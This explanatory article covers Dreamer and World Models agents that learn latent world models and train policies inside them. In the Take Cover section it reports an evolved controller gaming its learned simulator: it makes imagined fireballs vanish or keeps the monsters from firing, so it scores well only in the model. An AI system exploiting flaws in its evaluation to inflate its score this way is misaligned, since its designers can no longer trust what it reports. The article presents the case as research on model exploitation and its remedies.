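# Dreamer agents: reinforcement learning in an imagined latent world, and where the learned model misleads them

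## World models, latent states and the ways to train them

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement learning agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and practise inside it. A Dreamer agent compresses its observations into a short vector, predicts how that vector would change under different actions, and adjusts its behaviour based on the predicted results. The agent trains the model on data from the real environment, but learns how to act mostly from the model's predictions.

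Danijar Hafner is the first author of the papers on all four versions of Dreamer. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original agent, which learned to control simulated robots from camera images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, the first agent to reach human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games by learning purely inside a learned model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration and was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations or a curriculum. All ten trained agents found a diamond within 100 million steps, though by the end only 0.4% of episodes produced one. *Nature* published the DreamerV3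 paper in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds from recorded data alone.

### Acting for reward

Reinforcement learning is a set of methods for learning to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. The agent must judge its actions from the rewards alone, and a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it.

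Suppose a robot arm must push a cup of water across a table to a mark without tipping it. The observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The action is a motor command, which the agent sends ten times a second. The reward is 1 when the cup reaches the mark and 0 at every other step, and the episode ends early if the cup tips over.

The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

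G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, explains that discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps ahead the agent takes into account. At γ = 0.95 the horizon is 20 steps, or two seconds for the robot, and a reward five seconds away keeps only about 8% of its weight. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, which gives a horizon of 333 steps, and the same reward keeps 86%.

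A single image also rarely contains enough information to choose an action. A still picture of the cup does not show whether it is sliding or, if the cup is opaque, how full it is. Two situations that call for different pushes can therefore produce the same picture. This is called partial observability, and the remedy is memory. A simple form of memory is to give the policy the last few images at once, which reveals the cup's speed but not that somebody filled it half a minute ago. A recurrent network can retain older information because it carries a vector forward from step to step and updates it with each observation. Murphy notes that computing an exact probability for every possible hidden state of the world is intractable in general. Dreamer agents up to DreamerV3 use a recurrent network.

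### Why learn a model at all

Model-free agents can learn effective policies directly from real trials, without a model of the environment, but they need a great many trials. Hafner and colleagues reported that the first Dreamer averaged 823 on 20 simulated control tasks after 5 million environment steps, while D4PG, the best model-free agent in the comparison, averaged 786 after 100 million. A robot acting ten times a second without a break would take about six days to complete 5 million steps and about 116 days to complete 100 million.

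Later results support this too. DMLab is a suite of 30 three-dimensional tasks. After 100 million steps on it, DreamerV3 beat agents trained for a billion, but Hafner and colleagues say those agents were not designed to be data-efficient.

Real trials can also break things. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the robotics literature, lists hardware wear, safety and inefficient exploration among the problems of training in the real world. When a policy trains on a world model's predictions, its early mistakes, such as spilling water, do no physical damage.

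The protection is only partial because the model has to learn about spills from recorded data. If the data contain no tipped cups, its predictions about tipping are guesses. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) therefore recommends including past failures or controlled unsafe trials in the training data, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. A policy trained on predictions can also learn actions that score well only because the predictions are wrong, a failure called model exploitation.

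### Why predict latent states instead of images

Dreamer predicts a latent state, the compact vector in which the agent summarises what it has observed so far. Some systems use a more obvious model for the robot, which takes the current image and a push and outputs the next image.

The most obvious reason to predict compact vectors instead of images is that it takes less computation. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV2 can simulate 2,500 trajectories in parallel on one graphics processor because it generates no images while it learns behaviour. They also hypothesise that predicting compact vectors reduces the errors that accumulate when a model's predictions become its next inputs.

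Training methods also differ in what they lead a model to use its capacity for. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that latent prediction can focus on what determines future control, such as geometry and contact, and leave out pixel-level detail. Murphy explains that a model of limited size that minimises pixel error will tend to reproduce the background, because it fills most of the image, and may neglect a small moving object that the task depends on. In the robot's images, the grain of the table top covers thousands of pixels, while the gap under a tilting cup covers perhaps a dozen.

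A latent space alone does not solve this. Dreamer up to DreamerV3 still reconstructs the image from the latent state during training, to force information into the vector. This reconstruction again pushes the model to encode the wood grain, even though its predictions contain no pixels.

### The parts, with a cup

The encoder turns the current image, together with the agent's memory, into a latent state. For the robot, this might be a vector that reflects where the cup is, how fast it is sliding and how far it is leaning, although nobody assigns these meanings to the vector's entries, and a single entry may mix several of them.

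The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. It doesn't need the next image, so the agent can predict further ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the model. Dreamer agents up to DreamerV3 use a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which combines a deterministic memory with a random component. A reward head predicts the reward from a latent state. In this example, the reward indicates whether the cup has reached the mark. Similar heads predict whether the episode continues and reconstruct the image. The world model consists of the encoder, the dynamics model and these heads.

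Two more networks handle behaviour. The actor, or policy, takes a latent state and chooses a push. The critic estimates the expected return from a latent state.

To train the actor, the agent starts from a latent state in a recorded episode, say with the cup halfway across and leaning slightly. The actor picks a push, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and the reward head predicts the reward. Repeating this cycle produces a trajectory called an imagined rollout. In DreamerV3 the rollout lasts 15 steps, which is a second and a half for the robot, but the effective horizon is 333 steps, so the critic estimates the rewards that come after the rollout ends. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, the encoder updates the latent state and the actor picks an action without imagining a rollout.

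### Which loss changes which network

A neural network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss shows which way a small change to each adjustable weight would increase the loss, and training moves the weight the other way. When one network's output feeds into another, the chain rule of calculus carries the gradient back from the second network to the first, so an error in the reward head's prediction can change the encoder's weights.

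Suppose the encoder, with weights θ, computes z = e(x; θ) from an image x, and the reward head, with weights w, computes g(z; w). With a squared-error loss L = (g − r)² against the true reward r, the gradients are

∂L/∂w = 2(g − r) · ∂g/∂w

∂L/∂θ = 2(g − r) · ∂g/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

A stop-gradient, usually written sg(·), leaves a value unchanged but makes its derivative zero. If the reward head takes sg(z) as input instead of z, its prediction is the same and w is still trained, but the gradient in the second line becomes zero, so the encoder no longer changes to make rewards easier to predict. A designer can therefore feed one network's output into another without letting the second network's loss train the first.

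There are three broad ways to arrange the losses.

In staged training, the designer finishes training one part and freezes it before training the next. World Models (2018) made this approach well known and has three such stages. Designers still use it. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour*, for example, first trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a small vector and reconstruct the image from it. It then trains a recurrent network to predict the next vector. For the cup, the encoder would learn only from reconstruction error. The dynamics model would learn from its prediction errors, but those errors could not change the encoder, and the actor's failures could not change the encoder or the dynamics model.

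Interleaved training alternates between updating the world model and updating the actor, each with its own loss. In the pseudocode of the first Dreamer, the agent draws a batch of recorded sequences and updates the world model on them, training the encoder and dynamics model with one shared loss. It then imagines trajectories from the resulting latent states, updates the actor to raise the estimated return, and updates the critic to match that estimate. After several rounds, the actor runs in the environment and adds a new episode to the data. The encoder therefore learns from the dynamics model's prediction errors but not from the actor's loss.

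Single-objective training adjusts the encoder, dynamics model and actor to maximise the same objective. If the robot tips a cup because its latent state left out the lean, the gradient can reach the encoder and change what the latent state contains. The agent in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) partly uses this approach. Its encoder is trained on the unweighted sum of the errors in value, next latent state, reward and episode end, but the agent has no actor network and chooses actions by searching through predicted futures.

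| Arrangement | What changes the encoder | What changes the dynamics model | What changes the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | Its own loss, then nothing | Its own loss, then nothing | Reward, with the other parts frozen |
| Interleaved (Dreamer to DreamerV3) | World-model loss | The same world-model loss | Imagined return |
| Single-objective | The shared objective | The shared objective | The shared objective |

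Dreamer agents up to DreamerV3 train the encoder and dynamics model together and block the actor's gradients from changing either. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 both train the world model and policy in one loop with separate losses, although Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV2's world model as trained separately from the policy and DreamerV3's components as trained concurrently.

In the first Dreamer, the actor's gradient passes backwards through the dynamics model, because actions affect later rewards through the predicted states. Updating the actor changes only its own weights and leaves the dynamics model unchanged.

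Hafner and colleagues state that neither actor nor value gradients affect the world model in DreamerV2. DreamerV3 adds a second critic loss on recorded sequences to the one on imagined rollouts. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, which documents a widely available implementation, notes that this extra loss can also train the latent representation, because its inputs stay attached to the world model. Hafner and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they stopped reward and value gradients from shaping the representation, which implies that those gradients normally do shape it. Some information about the task therefore reaches DreamerV3's encoder through the reward head and the critic, but not through the actor's own loss.

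Dreamer does not train its dynamics model to maximize imagined return. If that were the only objective for every network, the dynamics model could increase the return by wrongly predicting that cups never tip. Any workable shared objective must also tie the model's predictions to real data.

It is much harder to say whether separating the stages does more good than harm. Zhao and colleagues grant that staged training is more stable and easier to carry out, but they object that it needs early exploration to produce data resembling what a better policy would later encounter, and often it does not. A robot that waves its arm at random will hardly ever bring a full cup near the mark, so an encoder frozen after that exploration has had little training signal for representing the last delicate centimetres. An interleaved agent keeps collecting data and can repair this, but its latent states shift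 in meaning as the encoder changes, and the actor and any safety monitor that reads those states must keep adapting. A frozen encoder gives engineers a stable representation to inspect, and it is unclear whether fitting the latent state to the task improves behaviour enough to justify giving that up.

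## World Models (2018): three parts trained in stages

The frozen encoder that Zhao and colleagues object to comes from *World Models* (2018), in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber taught agents to play two games by training an encoder, a dynamics model and a policy one after another. A shorter version appeared the same year as *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. Schmidhuber had been writing since 1990 about pairing a recurrent network that predicts the environment with a second network that acts in it.

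In CarRacing, the agent drives around a randomly generated track seen from above and earns points for covering the track's tiles quickly. It solves the task if it averages 900 points over 100 tracks. In Take Cover, a scenario in the Doom-based research platform VizDoom, monsters along one wall of a room throw fireballs at the agent, which can move left or right or stand still. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and it solves the task if it averages above 750.

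### The three stages

For each game, Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded the frames and actions from 10,000 episodes played by a policy that chose actions at random. They trained the encoder and dynamics model only on these recordings.

The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder. It turns a frame x of 64 by 64 pixels into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of a short code z, then draws z from that distribution. The code has 32 entries for CarRacing and 64 for Take Cover. A decoder reconstructs the frame as x̂, and both networks train on the loss

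L = ‖x − x̂‖² + KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) )

The first term penalises differences between the frame and its reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the code's distribution for differing from a standard Gaussian, which limits how much information the code can carry. The encoder trains for one pass through the data and then stays fixed.

The dynamics model comes next. The frozen encoder converts every recorded frame into a code, and a recurrent network learns to predict the next code from the current code z, the action a and its own memory h. A code describes only one frame, so z and h together make up the latent state. The network outputs a probability distribution, a weighted mixture of five Gaussians:

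p(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t) = Σ_k π_k N(μ_k, σ_k²)

The mixture of Gaussians is useful when more than one outcome is possible. For example, a monster may or may not throw a fireball. A single Gaussian would have to cover both outcomes with one broad distribution, placing most of its probability on frames that never occur. A mixture can give each outcome its own component.

The last part is the actor, which Ha and Schmidhuber call the controller. It is a single linear layer:

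a_t = W [z_t, h_t] + b

In CarRacing, the controller has 288 inputs, three outputs (steering, acceleration and brake) and 867 weights, compared with 4.3 million in the autoencoder and 422,368 in the dynamics model. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES finds the controller's weights. In each generation, it draws 64 candidate controllers from a Gaussian distribution over the weights, plays 16 episodes with each, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates with the best average scores. CMA-ES needs no gradients, but it works well only up to a few thousand weights, which is one reason the controller is small.

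Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledged that they could have trained the encoder and dynamics model together. They trained them separately because this was more practical and needed little tuning. It also saved memory because the second stage needs no images, so they could train on whole episodes of 1,000 frames on one graphics processor. The stages are separate enough to run on different machines. In Ha's guide to reproducing the work, *world models experiments* (2018), the reader copies files from one rented machine to another between stages and shuts down the machine that is no longer needed. The Take Cover experiment takes less than 24 hours in all.

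### How much the stages mattered for driving

In CarRacing, the controller trained in the real game and used the world model only for its inputs. It scored 906 ± 21, the first reported solution to the task. A controller that received z but not h wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored 632 ± 251. Adding a hidden layer to that controller raised its score to 788 ± 141.

The controller needed the recurrent network's memory, but Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2018) found in *Reproducing "World Models"* that training the network to predict made no measurable difference to the score. They rebuilt the system with a smaller computing budget and scored 860 ± 120 with a trained network and 870 ± 120 with one left at its random initial weights. Their explanation is that even an untrained recurrent network mixes earlier frames into its memory, so the controller can still work out the car's speed.

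Training in stages was not essential either. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (Risi and Stanley, 2019) used the same three parts but dropped the separate losses. Its genetic algorithm made random changes to the weights of all three and kept the versions that drove best, reaching a score of 903 ± 72. When only the controller evolved and the encoder and memory stayed random, the car never learned to drive. Since Tallec and colleagues did well with a random memory, the encoder is probably the part that needed training. *Deep Innovation Protection* (2020) later also used end-to-end evolution to solve Take Cover.

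### An encoder that never sees the reward

In CarRacing, neither the encoder nor the dynamics model was trained on rewards. The reconstructions showed the bias towards backgrounds that Murphy describes. In Doom, the encoder reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which doesn't affect survival, but often got the number of monsters wrong. In CarRacing, it failed to reproduce the road tiles that the agent earned points for visiting.

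If the encoder produces the same code for two frames that require different steering, the controller cannot distinguish them with any choice of weights W, unless the memory holds the missing information. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training the encoder together with a dynamics model that predicts rewards, but noted that the encoder might then need retraining for each new task.

Zhao and colleagues tested the staged approach in small grid worlds where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. For one version of their agent, they trained the encoder and model on a million random transitions and froze both before the agent began learning from reward. This version improved later than the jointly trained agent and performed worse. They presume the frozen representation caused the lower performance, but they did not isolate the cause.

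### Monsters that stopped firing

For Take Cover, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the dynamics model. They used the real game only to record random play and to test the finished controller. To make this possible, they had the model also predict whether the agent dies in the next frame. They needed no separate reward prediction because the score was the number of steps survived.

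The controller trained on imagined rollouts, in which the dynamics model draws each next code at random from its predicted distribution. The episode ends if the predicted probability of death is above 50%. Death is rare at any single step, and Ha and Schmidhuber found this cutoff more stable than drawing the outcome at random. The cutoff also means that the controller always survives a step with a 40% predicted chance of death.

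In early experiments, the controller learned to survive without dodging, using movements that would not have protected it in the real game. In some episodes, it moved so that the simulated monsters never fired. When a fireball began to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball vanish.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the dynamics model had learned from random movement, so its predictions for other patterns of movement were less reliable. Each move also updates the memory the model uses to predict the next frame, so a sidestep can change whether a fireball exists in the model. The controller received that whole memory as input, 1,024 numbers in the Doom version, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player read the game engine's internal state. Evolution keeps the candidate controllers that survive longest, whether they dodge fireballs or erase them.

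This became a standard example of model exploitation, which later work defined formally. Behaviour tuned in a simulator had failed in reality before, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites work on that problem from 1995. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour, classes the World Models case as a flaw in the environment rather than a badly chosen reward. That seems right, because the designers wanted the controller to stay alive, and it would have learned to do so if the simulated monsters had behaved like those in the actual game.

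### Adding randomness

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model's predictions more random. A parameter called the temperature, τ, changes the mixture before each draw:

π_k → π_k^{1/τ} / Σ_j π_j^{1/τ}  and  σ_k → √τ · σ_k

At τ = 1 the mixture is unchanged. Lower values concentrate the draws on the most likely component, and higher values make unlikely components more common and widen each Gaussian.

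In a simplified case with one component in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't, the chance of a shot at τ = 1 is 2% per step, so a full episode of 2,100 steps would contain about 42 shots. At τ = 0.5 the chance falls to 0.04% per step, an average of less than one shot per episode, and at τ = 0.1 it is practically zero. It rises to 3.3% at τ = 1.15 and 4.8% at τ = 1.30.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 episodes of the real game. The figures after ± show the spread between episodes.

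| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the model but no better than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. This failure differs slightly from the vanishing fireballs, because the controller doesn't need to exploit the model. Almost any behaviour earns the full score, so evolution doesn't favour controllers that dodge.

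Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back. It also makes the model harder to exploit, because exploits that depend on steering its memory through a precise sequence of states fail when random draws disrupt that sequence. Dodging still works despite the randomness. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game.

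With too much randomness, the simulated fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Survival then depends less on how the agent moves, so good and bad controllers score similarly and evolution has little basis for choosing between them. The controller trained at 1.30 barely passed the threshold of 750, although its results varied much less from episode to episode.

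The collapse at low temperatures is clear, but the best setting is less certain because the table doesn't include the spread across repeated training runs. Ha's released code uses a temperature of 1.25, and according to his guide, the controller should average more than 900 in the real game. The controller performs well compared with later ones. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) reports 1193 on Take Cover, and *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) notes that scores on this task vary widely for every method.

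Choosing the temperature is a bigger problem. As the temperature rises, the score in the model falls steadily, while the score in the real game peaks at an intermediate temperature. Choosing by the model's score would mean picking 0.10, which has the worst real-game score in the table. So finding the right temperature required testing controllers in the real game, even though none of them trained there.

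Raising the temperature can make fireballs more common only if the model already gives them some probability, and it cannot add situations missing from the recordings.

### Beyond random play

Random play was enough for these two games, but Ha and Schmidhuber did not expect it to be enough for harder ones, where an agent reaches parts of the world only after it has learned to act well. For those they proposed an iterative procedure, taken from an earlier paper of Schmidhuber's:

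1. Start with a dynamics model and a controller with random weights.
2. Play in the real environment and store the actions and observations.
3. Train the dynamics model on the stored data, and train the controller inside the dynamics model.
4. Go back to step 2 unless the agent has mastered the task.

The experiments in "World Models" amounted to one pass through this loop. Further passes could also make the model harder to exploit. A controller that relied on making fireballs vanish would get hit in step 2, and the next model would train on recordings of that mistake. The process may not settle, since each new model will have errors of its own.

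World Models proposed two additions. The controller could earn a bonus wherever the model predicted badly, which would encourage it to explore unfamiliar places. The model could also learn to predict the controller's next action, and so take over skills such as walking while the small controller learned harder ones. Ha and Schmidhuber worried that their recurrent network was too small to store everything in a growing dataset, and that it might lose earlier learning as it trained on new data. They left both the additions and these capacity problems to future work.

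Within months, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), which Ha co-authored, introduced PlaNet, the direct predecessor of Dreamer, and used it to test repeated data collection. PlaNet picks actions by searching through predicted futures and has no actor. It starts with five episodes of random actions, and after every 100 training updates it plays a new episode using its current model and adds it to the data. Hafner and colleagues compared this with a version that collected only random episodes. Collecting data with the improving agent helped on all six simulated control tasks and was necessary on three. One of the three was a two-legged walker that has to stand up before it can walk, and random joint movements are unlikely to get it upright.

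## Dreamer's world model: training encoder and dynamics together

PlaNet has the same convolutional encoder and decoder networks as World Models, but Hafner and colleagues trained them together with the dynamics model under one loss. Prediction errors therefore change the encoder's weights, unlike in World Models. All Dreamer agents up to DreamerV3 also train these parts together and use PlaNet's recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the RSSM as a common structure for latent world models.

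### A latent state in two parts

The RSSM splits the latent state into a memory h, which the model computes without any randomness, and a random state z, which it draws from a probability distribution. Three networks produce them at each step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

Suppose the robot has just pushed the cup. The recurrent network f combines the old memory, the old random state and the push into a new memory h_t. From h_t alone, without the new camera image x_t, the predictor p computes the prior, a distribution over the new random state z_t. The prior might put 80% probability on values that go with an upright cup and 20% on values that go with a tipping one. Together, f and p make up the dynamics model. The encoder q uses both h_t and x_t to compute the posterior, a second distribution over z_t. If the image shows the cup tipping,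 nearly all of the posterior lies on the tipping values. In the real environment, the agent draws z_t from the posterior.

The image affects the latent state only through z_t. Hafner and colleagues designed it this way because, if the image also fed directly into h_t, the decoder could copy it from there, z_t could carry no information, and the predictor would have nothing to learn.

To test whether the state needed both its random and deterministic parts, Hafner and colleagues trained PlaNet on the same six control tasks with each part removed in turn. A purely random state has trouble retaining information because the model redraws every number at every step. In one of the tasks, for example, a cart can roll out of the camera's view and the agent has to remember where it went. A random state could in theory learn to remember by setting some of its variances to zero, but training may not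 find that solution. A purely deterministic state can represent only one future, which, according to Hafner and colleagues, also makes it easy for the planner to exploit the model's errors.

Both parts helped on all six tasks, and without the random part the agent did not learn at all. Hafner and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can't observe everything about the starting position, so the tasks look random to it even though the simulator is deterministic. They also suggest that the noise may favour plans that leave some margin for error, which would be the same effect that raising the temperature had in World Models.

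### Why the prior has to match the posterior

An imagined rollout has no images after its recorded starting state, so the encoder can't compute z. Instead, p predicts ẑ, and f uses it to compute the next memory.

The reward head, however, trains on states from the encoder. If the prior produces values of ẑ that the encoder never would, the reward head receives inputs unlike its training data, and its predictions may be meaningless. Imagined rollouts are useful only if the prior's samples roughly match what the encoder would have produced given an image.

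Dreamer measures the gap with a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_z q(z) ln( q(z) / p(z) )

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Averaged over all the images that could follow the same history, the gap splits into two terms:

E_x KL(q ‖ p) = E_x KL(q ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

Here q̄ is the average of the posteriors for those images. KL(q̄ ‖ p) is the predictor's error. E_x KL(q ‖ q̄) is the information that the image adds to the memory, which no predictor can remove.

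Suppose a push tips the cup half the time, and the encoder uses one value of z for "tipped" and another for "upright". A prior that gives each value 50% is the best possible, but its average gap from the encoder's output is still ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the prior must predict the outcome without seeing the image. A prior that gives "upright" 90% has an average gap of 1.20 nats, of which 0.51 is avoidable. Training the prior removes the avoidable part, and cups then tip over in imagined rollouts about as often as they do in the recordings.

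All of this concerns predictions one step ahead, but a DreamerV3 rollout lasts 15 steps. Hafner and colleagues point out that a model with perfect one-step predictions would also be perfect over many steps, but when the network's size is limited, the best one-step model is generally not the best multi-step model. For PlaNet they tried latent overshooting, an extra loss that trains multi-step predictions to match the encoder's posteriors. It helped several of the dynamics models they tested, but the final agent with the RSSM did not need it, and they did not find it necessary for the first Dreamer either.

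One-step training seems to carry over to longer predictions. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five frames of an unseen video and the full list of actions, had it predict the next 45 frames, and decoded its predictions into images of a maze and a four-legged robot. These examples were chosen, so we can't tell from them how often such predictions go wrong.

### The loss, term by term

DreamerV3 trains its world model on batches of 16 recorded sequences of 64 steps each. It stores latent states alongside the recordings, so that a sequence taken from the middle of an episode can start with a memory of what came before, and it overwrites them with fresh ones as the networks change. In the version published in *Nature*, Hafner and colleagues give the loss as a sum over the steps:

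L = Σ_t ( 1 · L_pred + 1 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep )

L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL( sg(q) ‖ p ))

L_rep = max(1, KL( q ‖ sg(p) ))

The prediction loss L_pred has a term each for the image x, the reward r and the continuation flag c, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. Each term is small when the corresponding head gives the recorded value a high probability. The image term amounts to a squared error over the pixels.

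The dynamics loss L_dyn and the representation loss L_rep contain the same divergence and always have the same value, but they apply the stop-gradient, sg, to different terms. L_dyn holds the posterior fixed, so the predictor moves towards the encoder. L_rep holds the prior fixed instead, which moves the encoder towards the predictor.

| Loss | Weight | Networks it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Image prediction | 1 | Decoder, encoder, recurrent network |
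| Reward prediction | 1 | Reward head, encoder, recurrent network |
| Continuation prediction | 1 | Continuation head, encoder, recurrent network |
| Dynamics | 1 | Predictor, recurrent network, and the encoder through earlier steps |
| Representation | 0.1 | Encoder, recurrent network |

The dynamics loss also trains the encoder, even though its stop-gradient blocks the path to the encoder's output at step t. The prior at step t depends on h_t, which depends on z_{t−1}, and the encoder produced z_{t−1} one step earlier. The gradient can travel back along that path, so the encoder learns to store whatever will help predict the next state, such as the cup's speed.

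Gradients must also pass through the random draw of z. In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 the draw picks one of several categories, which has no useful derivative. Hafner and colleagues get around this with a straight-through gradient, which computes

z = sample + probs − sg(probs)

The two copies of the probabilities cancel, so z equals the sample. The last copy contributes no gradient, so the network trains as if z were the probabilities. The resulting estimate of the true gradient is biased but easy to compute.

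The loss descends from the one in PlaNet, which maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded images given the actions:

ln p(x_{1:T} | a_{1:T}) ≥ Σ_t ( E_q[ ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) ] − E_q[ KL(q ‖ p) ] )

The autoencoder loss in World Models has the same form, but it measures the encoder's divergence from a fixed standard Gaussian, so it penalises information about the cup's position equally whether or not the position was predictable. The RSSM replaces the fixed Gaussian with a learned prediction, so information that the memory already supplies adds nothing to the divergence.

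### KL balancing and free bits

The divergence can lead the encoder astray in two opposite ways.

In one failure, the latent state z ignores the observation. If the encoder outputs the same distribution for every image, the predictor can match it exactly and the divergence falls to zero. But images reach the memory only through z, so the decoder would have no information about them and could do no better than output an average picture. The prediction loss penalizes this, but early in training the decoder has hardly learned to use z, and removing information from z can be the easier way to lower the total loss.

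Free bits protect against this. The max(1, ·) in both losses makes them constant whenever the divergence is below 1 nat, so their gradients are zero and only the prediction loss changes the networks. One nat per step is less information than two yes-or-no facts. The low weight of 0.1 on the representation loss probably does more to keep detailed images in the latent state, because above the threshold each nat of information the encoder adds raises the weighted representation loss by only 0.1.

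The opposite failure is a latent state too irregular to predict. An encoder trained only to help the decoder might give two nearly identical pictures of the cup unrelated codes. The decoder could learn to decode both, but the predictor would have to spread its probability over many codes, and imagined rollouts would soon turn to noise. The representation loss discourages the encoder from producing such codes.

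A plain KL divergence pulls the encoder and the predictor towards each other with equal weight. Early in training the predictor is bad, so the encoder gives up information to match its predictions. KL balancing, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in DreamerV2, gives the predictor's side a weight of 0.8 and the encoder's side 0.2, so the predictor changes more than the encoder. DreamerV3 uses weights of 1 and 0.1, although its first preprint, from January 2023, used 0.5 and 0.1.

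DreamerV2's ablation is fairly strong evidence that KL balancing matters. The technique improved the score on 44 of 55 Atari games, lowered it on 6 and made little difference on 5. Without it, the median score relative to a professional human player fell from 1.64 to 0.84. The experiment used only two training runs per game and a slightly earlier version of the agent, but such a large and widespread difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In DreamerV3's ablation on 14 tasks, KL balancing together with free bits contributed more than any other robustness technique.

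The combination also removed the need to tune the KL weight, which controls how strongly the encoder is regularized. Complex three-dimensional scenes need strong regularization because much of their detail is irrelevant to control, while simple games need less because a single pixel may matter. For DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 on Atari and 1 on continuous control, and recommended searching between 0.1 and 3 for a new task. DreamerV3 uses the same weights for every task.

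The divergence can also spike when the prior gives almost no probability to what the encoder then outputs. To limit these spikes, DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior. With 64 classes, no class can then have a probability below 0.016%, so the divergence for one variable stays under 9 nats.

### From Gaussian to categorical states

| | PlaNet and Dreamer (2019) | DreamerV2 | DreamerV3 |
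|---|---|---|---|
| Random state z | 30 Gaussian variables | 32 variables of 32 classes | Variables of 16 to 96 classes, depending on model size |
| Memory h | 200 numbers | 600 numbers | 1,024 to 12,288 numbers |
| Weight on predictor and encoder sides of the divergence | Equal | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 0.1 |
| Free nats | 3 | None | 1 |
| Reward loss | Squared error | Squared error | Two-hot classification |

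In PlaNet and the first Dreamer, z is a list of 30 numbers, each drawn from its own Gaussian. DreamerV2 replaces them with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 classes. The change improved the score on 42 of the 55 Atari games and lowered it on 8.

Hafner and colleagues say they don't know why categorical states work better than Gaussian ones, but offer four hypotheses. The first is that a categorical prior can exactly match the average of two sharp categorical distributions, as needed for the cup that tips half the time, because that average is also categorical. A single Gaussian prior can't match the average of two narrow Gaussians, which has two peaks. World Models handled this problem with a mixture of five Gaussians. The other hypotheses are that sparse codes generalise better, that straight-through gradients are less prone to vanish or explode, and that categories suit the abrupt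 changes in Atari games, such as entering a new room. Making the state discrete was not enough by itself, because a larger number of two-valued variables did worse.

A categorical state also has a fixed capacity. A variable with 32 classes carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so 32 of them carry at most 160 bits, enough for about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ different states. A 64 × 64 greyscale Atari frame at 8 bits per pixel takes up 32,768 bits, about 200 times as many as the state.

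One frame can add at most 160 bits of information. The memory h keeps information from earlier frames, so the model does not need to fit the whole scene into z every time. A frame usually adds less than the limit, because the average information that z gives about the image beyond the memory can't exceed the average divergence. At an average divergence of 1 nat, a frame adds at most 1.44 bits on average, less than 1% of the capacity.

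The 160-bit figure is for DreamerV2. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues increase the number of classes with model size, from 16 in the smallest model to 64 in the default 200-million-parameter model and 96 in the largest. With 64 classes each, 32 variables can carry 192 bits.

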